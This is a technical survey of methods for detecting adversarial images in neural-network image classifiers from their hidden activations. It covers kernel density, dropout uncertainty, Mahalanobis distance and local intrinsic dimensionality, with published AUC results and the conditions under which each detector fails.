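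Yet 98.8% of the same BIM-b images had a lower density than their originals. Their density made them look like outliers, even though their low uncertainty made them look like confident members of the wrong class. If the attack pushed activations beyond their natural range, that would explain both results, but Feinman and colleagues did not test this. The effect on uncertainty also depends on the data and the network. On MNIST, 60.7% of BIM-b images had higher uncertainty than their originals.

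Adversarial images near a decision boundary can also have activations close to those of natural images. On CIFAR-10, nearly a quarter of BIM-a images had a density at least as high as their originals, compared with 2% on MNIST. One plausible reason is that the CIFAR-10 network classified only 82.6% of clean images correctly, against 98.7% for the MNIST network. A network that often misclassifies clean images has natural images near its boundaries, so an adversarial image that stops there has more natural images around it.

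The attacker's choice of target matters for a similar reason. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) tested a detector on attacks against a network that recognised 500 people. The detector measured how far an image's activations were from a typical example or average of each person at 16 points in the network, and a second network used the sequence of distances to classify the image as natural or adversarial. With the configuration that worked best on targeted attacks, the AUC against Carlini-Wagner images was 0.904 when the attack aimed at a particular person and 0.599 when it aimed at any wrong person. For BIM it fell less, from 0.986 to 0.929.

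Massoli and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack usually finds the adversarial image closest to the original. The attack can cause the face to be mistaken for any other person, including one whose face the network already represents similarly, so the activations need to change less. On average, the activations of untargeted images were also closer than those of targeted images to the average activations of the person they were mistaken for.

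### Changing many pixels or a few

The number of altered pixels matters most directly in the first layer. If the layer's filters cover three by three pixels and move one pixel at a time, one altered pixel affects at most nine positions in each filter's output. An attack that alters 32 pixels of an MNIST digit, the average for JSMA, therefore affects at most 288 of the 784 positions. FGSM can affect nearly all of them, usually with a smaller change at each. Neurons in later layers depend on more of the image, and those in a fully connected layer depend on all of it, so this difference between the attacks shrinks.

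Attacks that change only a few pixels do not necessarily leave activations closer to those of natural inputs. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack made changes of almost the same Euclidean size, but 92.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images had a lower density than their originals, compared with 70.1% of the FGSM images. The size of the change in pixels evidently does not determine where the activations end up. The two attacks also choose their changes differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of pixels changed.

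*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that few-pixel attacks are a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions, not the result of a rare flaw.

### Which layer the defender observes

Ma and colleagues tested how depth affects detection using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), their estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point. They computed the LID of clean, noisy and Carlini-Wagner adversarial images at each of 26 stages in a CIFAR-10 network, counting the input and every operation, such as pooling, as separate stages. They then measured how well LID separated the adversarial images from the others at each stage.

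The scores did not separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones in the convolutional and pooling stages (1 to 17). They began to do so, with an AUC above 0.5, only in the fully connected layers (stages 18 to 24). At the final softmax stage, adversarial images had markedly higher scores than clean and noisy images, whose scores were similar to each other. Ma and colleagues suggest that the fully connected and softmax stages may be more sensitive to adversarial changes than the convolutional ones.

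Later layers cannot add information, so the adversarial change must already be present in the convolutional layers. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scores of adversarial and natural inputs overlapped in those layers because LID depends on distances between activations, and a small adversarial change hardly alters those distances until later layers amplify it.

An attacker who aims at the activations themselves can also change the late layers most.

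### Copying the activations of another image

Sabour and colleagues replaced the usual goal of a wrong label with a more demanding one. They took a source image $I_s$, such as a photograph of a car, and an unrelated guide image $I_g$, such as a photograph of a dog. They then searched for an image that looks like the source but has the guide's activations at a chosen layer $k$:

$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta,$$

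where $\phi_k$ gives the activations at that layer. With $\delta = 10$ on the 0–255 scale, people could hardly see the change and could not make out the guide in it.

At Caffenet's last hidden layer, the distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. At the second convolutional layer, with the same limit on pixel changes, it averaged 66%. The search did not use labels, but in a test on 100 pairs the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's.

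The altered images' activations also resembled those of natural images near the guide. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activations of natural images around the guide, and the altered image fitted it well. Images from an ordinary wrong-label attack fitted the corresponding model poorly. An attacker who targets the activations can therefore largely avoid the traces that an ordinary attack leaves in a late layer.

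This is possible partly because the last hidden layer has only 4,096 numbers, while the image has 154,587. Many different images must therefore share almost the same activations, and some of them look like the source. The number of neurons is not the whole explanation, since the search got closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer than at an earlier stage with fewer neurons. The network's structure also seems to play a part, because in an untrained network with random, mutually perpendicular weights, the remaining distance at the last hidden layer was again 12%. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, however, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

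An attack that matches a natural input's activations at one layer can still leave differences at other layers. In the matched images, 78% of active first-layer neurons were still shared with the source image, compared with 12% in the last hidden layer. A car image altered to match a dog therefore has activations like a car's in the early layers and like a dog's in the later ones, whereas a natural photograph of a dog would resemble other dogs at every layer.

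Massoli and colleagues show that a detector can use the path an input's activations take across layers. They adapted the matching attack to face recognition, where systems often compare activations directly instead of assigning a class. Before the attack, the system accepted 4.0% of pairs of different people as the same person. When they altered one face in each pair to match the other person, it accepted 92.8%. Their best path detector, trained only on ordinary attacks, still separated these altered images from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.98.

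The AUC was at most 0.70 against untargeted matching images. These attacks stopped as soon as the system picked a wrong person, so the path had less distance to cover. The attacker also did not try to copy the path itself, but could have added the activations of other layers to the objective to try to do so.

### Where adversarial examples lie

Researchers disagree about why such images exist, and their explanations have different implications for overlap. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* suggested that adversarial examples might occupy many tiny pockets, so improbable that natural images almost never fall into them, but so widely scattered that there is one near every image. The paper compares them to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that gets the sign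 of every irrational number right and of every rational number wrong. It is almost never wrong on numbers drawn at random, but there are numbers it misclassifies arbitrarily close to every number.

If this account is right, clean and adversarial images hardly overlap in pixel space, but telling them apart requires extreme precision. A pocket can lie among natural images of the wrong class and far from any boundary. A density score averages over a neighbourhood much larger than the pocket, so it would give an adversarial image in the pocket the same score as its natural neighbours. Feinman and colleagues list this as an especially hard case to detect.

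Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions rather than scattered pockets. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, it stayed misclassified over a long, unbroken stretch. Different classifiers also tended to make the same mistake. When a deep maxout network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Pockets specific to each classifier would not produce such agreement. They concluded that the regions are broad because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs.

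Tanay and Griffin agree that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity, but they reject the argument that the number of pixels explains them. More pixels increase an attack's effect on the classifier's weighted sum, but they also increase the sum itself, so the ratio stays the same. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the adversarial changes were no more or less noticeable than before. They also built two classes of images, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples.

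One explanation starts from the data manifold, the thin region of image space that natural images occupy. The boundary between two classes cuts through this region and continues outside it, where no training image constrains its direction. The boundary can therefore tilt until it runs very close to the data without causing errors on natural images.

For example, suppose an input has two coordinates. The first, $u$, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second, $v$, is almost always within 0.002 of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $u + 100v$ gets almost all natural inputs right, because $100v$ is almost always within 0.2 of zero. But changing $v$ from 0 to −0.02 moves the score of an input of the first class from 1 to −1, which is the score of a typical input of the second class.

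The example also shows why images that lie off the manifold can still have natural activations. A detector that measures $v$ would catch the attack, since −0.02 is ten times further from zero than natural values usually go. But if the hidden layer contains only the sum $u + 100v$, no detector working on that layer can catch it. On this account, adversarial and natural inputs should overlap little in pixel space, but their activations may or may not overlap, depending on whether the network preserves the coordinate whose value is unusual.

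Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, dispute that adversarial changes are mere aberrations. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

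A non-robust feature helps predict the class of natural inputs, but an attacker can manipulate it. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats, but an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features because they improve accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen target label, then replaced the true label with the target. The new dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target depended on the true class, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images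 of the target class.

In one experiment, researchers altered unrelated images so that their activations in an ordinary network's second-to-last layer matched those of images from a target class. The altered images still looked like the originals, but a network trained on them with the target labels did well on natural images. The copied activations therefore contained real information about the target class.

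On this account, neurons that respond to non-robust features should react to an adversarial image much as they do to a natural image of the target class. A detector would therefore have to identify a conflict between those features and the visible content, such as the texture of a cat combined with the shape of a dog. This may be difficult if robust and non-robust features are mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with the patterns robust features detect.

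Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and newer evidence supports this. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether an image that fooled one network also changed the average output of four others, trained the same way from different random starts. If it did, the attack had probably used features of the data. If the average hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the first network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

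On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, 64% of the successful images changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between natural images of the two classes. This share fell to 40% at a limit of 3 and 0.2% at a limit of 8. A network trained on images built to fool only one network, with randomly chosen target labels, reached 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary adversarial images in the same experiment. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two types probably form a continuum.

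Crawford and colleagues found that random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training restored the correct label for 86% of "bugs", which are images built to fool only one network. Ordinary adversarial images made with a larger limit on pixel changes, 16, kept the wrong label 95% of the time. The study examined outputs and not hidden activations, but its results suggest that a larger change to the pixels can make an adversarial image behave more like a natural image of the wrong class.

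## Density, uncertainty and distance from class averages

Three measures from 2017 and 2018 became standard baselines for detectors that use hidden activations. Kernel density measures how many training images have similar activations. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies when random neurons are turned off. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations are from the average of the nearest class. Each measure gives an image a single score, and they fail on different kinds of overlap between adversarial and natural images.

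### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples lie outside the thin region that natural images occupy, so few training images should have activations close to theirs. Suppose the network labels an image $x$ as class $t$. The detector takes the image's activations in the last hidden layer, $\phi(x)$, and compares them with those of every training image in that class, $X_t$:

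$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image with the same activations as the test image adds 1 to the sum, and one with distant activations adds almost nothing. The detector flags the test image if the sum is low.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines which training images count as close. With $\sigma = 1$, a training image at a distance of 1 adds 0.37 and one at a distance of 3 adds 0.0001. With $\sigma = 4$, they add 0.94 and 0.57. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and ordinary new images that fall into them look unusual. If the bandwidth is too large, the estimate blurs the difference between crowded and empty regions.

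Ma and colleagues used bandwidths of 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, because these gave the highest average AUC over the attacks they studied. A defender who does not know the attacks has to choose the bandwidth another way, for example by picking the one that best fits the training data.

A density-based detector misses an adversarial image when the attack moves its activations into a crowded part of the wrong class. The image then has as many close neighbours as a natural member of that class, so no density threshold separates the two. The detector also wrongly flags natural images whose activations lie in sparse regions.

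### Uncertainty from repeated runs

Feinman and colleagues expected density to miss adversarial images close to the wrong class, so they added a measure that does not depend on distance. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each step. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but they kept it on and ran each image through the network 50 times, with different neurons switched off each time. They relied on a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, one that combines many possible functions and measures how much their outputs differ.

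If run $i$ gives the vector of class probabilities $\hat y_i$, and there are $T$ runs, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i^\top \hat y_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big),$$

which is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. For example, with two classes, suppose three runs give one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The uncertainty is 0.12. If the runs give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, it is only 0.00013.

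High uncertainty is a sign that an image is near a boundary between classes. Measuring uncertainty therefore fails to detect attacks such as BIM-b, which move images far past the boundary. It also fails when many natural images are ambiguous, since the network is as uncertain about them as about adversarial images at the boundary.

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score from labelled examples and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the image is adversarial. For each dataset, they trained one detector on all their attacks together. The overall AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN.

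### Scores on three datasets

Ma and colleagues compared the measures a year later, training a separate detector for each attack. They discarded images that the network misclassified before any attack, used 80% of the rest for training, and tested on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images. The noise was as large as the adversarial change. The table gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Measure | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
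|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density | 0.781 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.952 |
| | Uncertainty | 0.324 | 0.916 | 0.255 | 0.887 | 0.713 |
| | Both | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| | Uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| | Both | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | Density | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
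| | Uncertainty | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.871 |
| | Both | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |

Density did best against BIM-b on all three datasets, which fits the earlier finding that 98.8% of BIM-b images on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than their originals. On CIFAR-10, it did worst against FGSM, with an AUC of 0.649. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 13% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

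Which attacks are easiest to detect depends on the dataset. Density detected BIM-a well on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, JSMA was the hardest attack to detect by density, but uncertainty detected it fairly well. Combining the two measures helped most when one was weak and the other worked fairly well, and added little when both were weak, as with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues' own measure, LID, had a higher AUC in all fifteen comparisons.

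### How uncertainty fell below chance

Uncertainty had an AUC of 0.973 against BIM-b on CIFAR-10 but 0.255 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 score was high because the detector had trained on BIM-b and learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of an attack. The AUC of 0.0265 mentioned earlier came from a detector that had trained on FGSM and learned to associate high uncertainty with attacks.

The MNIST result is stranger, because that detector had also trained on BIM-b and still ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues do not explain it, but logistic regression can produce such a result. With one score, whether it links high or low values to adversarial images depends on which group has the higher average, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every clean image scores 2, three quarters of adversarial images score 1 and the rest score 20. The adversarial average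 is 5.75, so the detector gives higher scores a higher probability of being adversarial, and its AUC is 0.25.

Noisy images may also have contributed. In Feinman and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the network was more uncertain about most BIM-b images than about their originals, but it was more uncertain about only 35.6% of them than about the matching noisy images. The detector is supposed to pass both original and noisy images, and a single threshold cannot separate adversarial images from both groups when the adversarial scores tend to lie between theirs.

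### Distance from the nearest class average

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the comparison with individual training images by a comparison with class averages. If $f(x)$ is the vector of activations in a layer, and class $c$ has $N_c$ of the $N$ training images, the detector first computes an average for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

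$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary around their class averages, and which neurons vary together. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

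Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation according to the usual variation in its direction. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in either neuron would add 1 to the squared Euclidean distance. After scaling, it adds 0.01 if it occurs in the first neuron and 100 if it occurs in the second.

Lee and colleagues justified the formula with a link to the network's last layer. Suppose the activations $h$ of each class follow a normal distribution, with a different average for each class but the same covariance. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density for class $c$ is

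$$-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, so the probabilities have the same form as a softmax layer's output. Lee and colleagues inferred that a trained network's activations might follow such distributions. This inference could be wrong, because a softmax layer can also work well on activations with other distributions. But they found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest average was as accurate as using the network's own output.

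The full detector adds two steps. First, it nudges each image slightly to reduce its distance, using the same kind of gradient step as FGSM, and then measures the distance again. In the paper's experiments, this tended to separate ordinary inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. Second, it computes a distance at the end of every block of layers and combines the distances using weights fitted by logistic regression on clean, noisy and adversarial images.

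Distances from earlier blocks often worked better than the last layer's distance against DeepFool, an attack that estimates where the nearest class boundary is and moves the input just across it. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had found that LID separated adversarial images only in late layers. The rescaling probably explains part of the difference, since a small change can count heavily in the Mahalanobis distance before later layers have amplified it. The two studies also used different networks and attacks.

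Distance from class averages takes little computation or storage. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) points out that detectors based on hidden activations often have to store many activation vectors or compute distances between pairs of them. For a layer of 512 neurons and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, density requires storing 25.6 million numbers, while the ten class averages and the covariance matrix take about 267,000.

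### Overlap that defeats the distance

The distance cannot separate an adversarial image from natural images of the wrong class if its activations are just as close to that class's average. The shared covariance makes this overlap more likely when some classes vary more than others. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B, and the classes are equally common. The shared standard deviation is 2.24. An adversarial image 4 units from A's average is very unusual for A, but dividing by the shared standard deviation gives a distance of only 1.8. A natural image of B that is 6 units from B's average is fairly ordinary for B, but its distance is 2.7, so the detector ranks it as more suspicious than the adversarial image.

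In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise the shared covariance for a similar reason and estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. They also leave suspect data out of their estimates, because a few corrupted training images can distort an ordinary average or covariance.

An image can also be unusual by being too close to the class average. If a class's activations in a layer of 512 neurons followed a normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distances of its natural images from that average would have a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. An adversarial image with a squared distance of 100 would be far outside this range, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss it. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that the Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference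 in spread between ordinary and unfamiliar data, because it accounts only for the spread of the ordinary data.

### Lee and colleagues' results by attack

Lee and colleagues tested the distance on two deeper networks, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Where a cell has two AUCs, the first is for a detector trained on the attack being tested, and the second is for a detector trained only on FGSM.

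| Network | Dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.834 / 0.834 | 0.873 / 0.880 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.992 / 0.983 | 0.776 / 0.756 | 0.871 / 0.862 |
| | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.993 / 0.991 | 0.951 / 0.935 | 0.970 / 0.970 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.969 / 0.964 | 0.853 / 0.820 | 0.918 / 0.910 |
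| | SVHN | 0.996 | 0.972 / 0.954 | 0.957 / 0.722 | 0.922 / 0.867 |

FGSM, which was detected almost perfectly, is a crude attack. On CIFAR-10, its largest change to any pixel was about three times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, yet the ResNet still classified 24% of the altered images correctly, compared with almost none under Carlini-Wagner. Detection was weaker against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which both search for small changes. Training the detector only on FGSM examples usually lowered detection performance only slightly, but on SVHN it cut the ResNet's AUC against DeepFool from 0.957 to 0.722.

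The paper's best-known result is 95.8% against Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. The introduction describes this figure as the share of attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUC. If the scores for natural and adversarial inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.958 corresponds to detecting about 79% of attacks at that rate.

Kernel density did much worse in these tests. Lee and colleagues combined it with the network's highest class probability, a simpler sign of uncertainty than dropout. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, this combination had an AUC of 0.587 on the DenseNet and 0.559 on the ResNet. Ma and colleagues reported 0.938 for density and dropout uncertainty on a smaller network. After training on FGSM images, Lee and colleagues' combination usually rated natural images as more likely to be adversarial than BIM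 images, with AUCs of 0.031 and 0.162, so the drop below chance also occurred without dropout.

### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the distance worked so well even though they found its underlying assumption, that all classes share one covariance, implausible. A softmax layer compares activations mainly by their direction from the origin, so each class tends to form a ray pointing outwards, and rays pointing in different directions cannot share one covariance.

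To answer this, they split it into parts. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by how much the data vary along each. If $y_i$ is an image's deviation along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the usual variance in that direction, then

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the first nine of 512 directions were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as using all of them. The other 503 gave only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. But the distance computed from those 503 alone was better at telling SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the first nine and 0.939 for all 512. FGSM images also varied more than clean ones in directions where clean images hardly vary.

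Kamoi and Kobayashi then removed the classes and measured each image's distance from the average of all training images. Against the four attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this version scored within 0.005 of the original, but on CIFAR-100 its AUC against DeepFool was 0.735 instead of 0.853. In most cases, though, the nearest class average contributed little. Lee and colleagues' derivation contains a hint of this, because the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels out of the class probabilities but remains in the distance.

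The distance should therefore detect attacks that are designed only to change the label and that leave large deviations in directions that have little effect on it. But if these directions hardly affect the label, an attacker may be able to remove the deviations and keep the wrong label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that detection of a different type of adversarial image fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker added a small penalty for distance.

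### Tests from 2026

The scores from 2017 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, since both networks and attacks have changed. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) included the Mahalanobis detector in a comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet than Lee and colleagues used. The paper reports accuracy rather than AUC, and the detector reached 91.3% against PGD, 73.8% against FGSM, 73.6% against Carlini-Wagner and 68.9% against AutoAttack, the standard combination of stronger attacks. The FGSM result is far lower than one would expect from Lee and colleagues' AUC of 0.999, so the earlier score evidently depended on the particular set-up.

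Accuracy was close to 50% for attacks that blurred the image, rotated it, flipped a few pixels or changed its frequency content. Whether that counts as failure depends partly on the detector's purpose, since Feinman et al. and Ma et al. wanted their detectors to ignore random noise.

Kaul and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was between 0.65 and 0.67 against each of the six attacks. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, flagging every image would score 0.67. Kaul and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which did better in every test, and they may not have tuned the older one as carefully.

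*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a different weakness, found in tests on 1,002 AI-generated faces altered with PGD so that a deepfake detector would classify them as real. The researchers fitted one normal distribution to a detector's second-to-last-layer activations for real images and another to those for fakes, then scored each image by its distance from the nearer mean. This score separated adversarial images from all others with an AUC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

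Part of the reason was JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. The AUC was 0.022 against real photographs that the researchers had compressed heavily and 0.182 against those they had compressed more lightly. Compression moved harmless photographs further from the averages than the attack moved the adversarial images. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag nearly all the heavily compressed photographs.

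A detector that combined distances from five layers did well in a pilot but failed at a larger scale. In the pilot, which used 100 images of each kind, it separated adversarial images from real, fake and compressed ones with an AUC of 1.000. The researchers then refitted the distributions on a much larger collection that included all 24,404 images of a competition's test set, and the detector caught none of their 1,002 adversarial images. The average distance had risen from 224 to 1,514, so the decision rule learned in the pilot no longer fitted the scores. Cross-validation still gave an AUC of 1.000, which suggests that the scores of adversarial and other images still did not overlap. But the researchers tried five ways to repair the detector, including rescaling the activations and setting a new threshold, and recovered at most 4.4% of the adversarial images.

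## Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how an image's neighbours are arranged, while density scores depend only on how near they are. Ma and colleagues used LID to tell apart two equally dense points. It did better than density and uncertainty in their tests, but later tests with other networks and attack settings were much less favourable.

### Dimension from the growth of volume

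Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or $2^2$. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or $2^3$. In $m$ dimensions volume grows in proportion to $r^m$, so two radii and their volumes are enough to work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

For data, the number of points within a given distance replaces volume. Suppose 10 training images have activations within a distance of 1 from those of a new image. If 40 lie within a distance of 2, the data around the new image look two-dimensional. If 320 do, the data look five-dimensional, because $320 = 10 \times 2^5$. The estimated dimension can be far smaller than the number of neurons, since the activations of a 512-neuron layer may lie close to a curved surface with only a few dimensions.

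The formal definition uses $F(r)$, the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the fraction equals $m$ at every radius. Real data rarely follow this rule exactly, so LID need not be a whole number.

In practice $F$ is unknown, and LID has to be estimated from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. Assume that the power law holds out to the farthest of them. A distance $r_i$ then has probability density $m\,r_i^{m-1}/r_k^m$, and the best estimate is the $m$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

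$$\frac{k}{m} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Ma and colleagues took this estimator from Amsaleg and colleagues' *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015).

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of the ratios of each distance to the largest are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the estimated dimension, which is the negative reciprocal of the average, is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the estimate is about 8.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

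The LID estimate depends only on the ratios of the distances to the neighbours. Neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40 also give 1.7, although the region is much emptier. LID can therefore separate points that have the same density, but it can also miss an image that is far from all the training data if the ratios of its distances are ordinary.

The estimate is also noisy. With 20 neighbours, its standard deviation is about a quarter of its average, even if the distances follow the power law exactly. A rise in dimension from 10 to 12 at a single layer would usually be too small to distinguish from that noise.

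### How an attack changes the estimate

Ma and colleagues expected attacks to raise LID. A clean image lies on a surface of fairly low dimension. An attack can alter every pixel, so it will probably push the image slightly off that surface. The altered image's neighbours are then likely to come from the surfaces of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one surface does.

Moving a point off a surface can raise the estimate even if its neighbours stay the same. Suppose a point and its neighbours lie on a straight line, with the neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the point. If the point moves 3 units at right angles to the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0, and the estimate rises from 1.69 to 4.2. A move of 0.3 units raises it only to 1.73. The estimate rises substantially once the move is comparable to the distances between neighbours, which fits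 Ma and colleagues' finding that LID separated adversarial images only in a network's later layers.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of an altered point and showed that the bounds rise with the size of the alteration.

The estimate falls again, however, if an attack moves the activations all the way onto another class's surface, because the distances then regain the proportions typical of that class. Most of the images that Sabour and colleagues matched to a guide image shared the guide's three nearest neighbours. The matched images should therefore have an LID close to the guide's at the matched layer.

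Whether adversarial examples have a higher or lower intrinsic dimension than natural ones also depends on what one measures. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients and predicts that it is lower for adversarial examples.

### One estimate per layer

To train the detector, Ma and colleagues divided clean images into minibatches of 100. They made two altered copies of each image, one using an adversarial attack and one by adding random noise of the same size. They ran all three versions through the network and, at each layer, estimated LID from the distances to the $k$ nearest clean images in the minibatch. On their CIFAR-10 network, each image had 26 estimates. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these estimates, with adversarial images as one class and clean and noisy images as the other.

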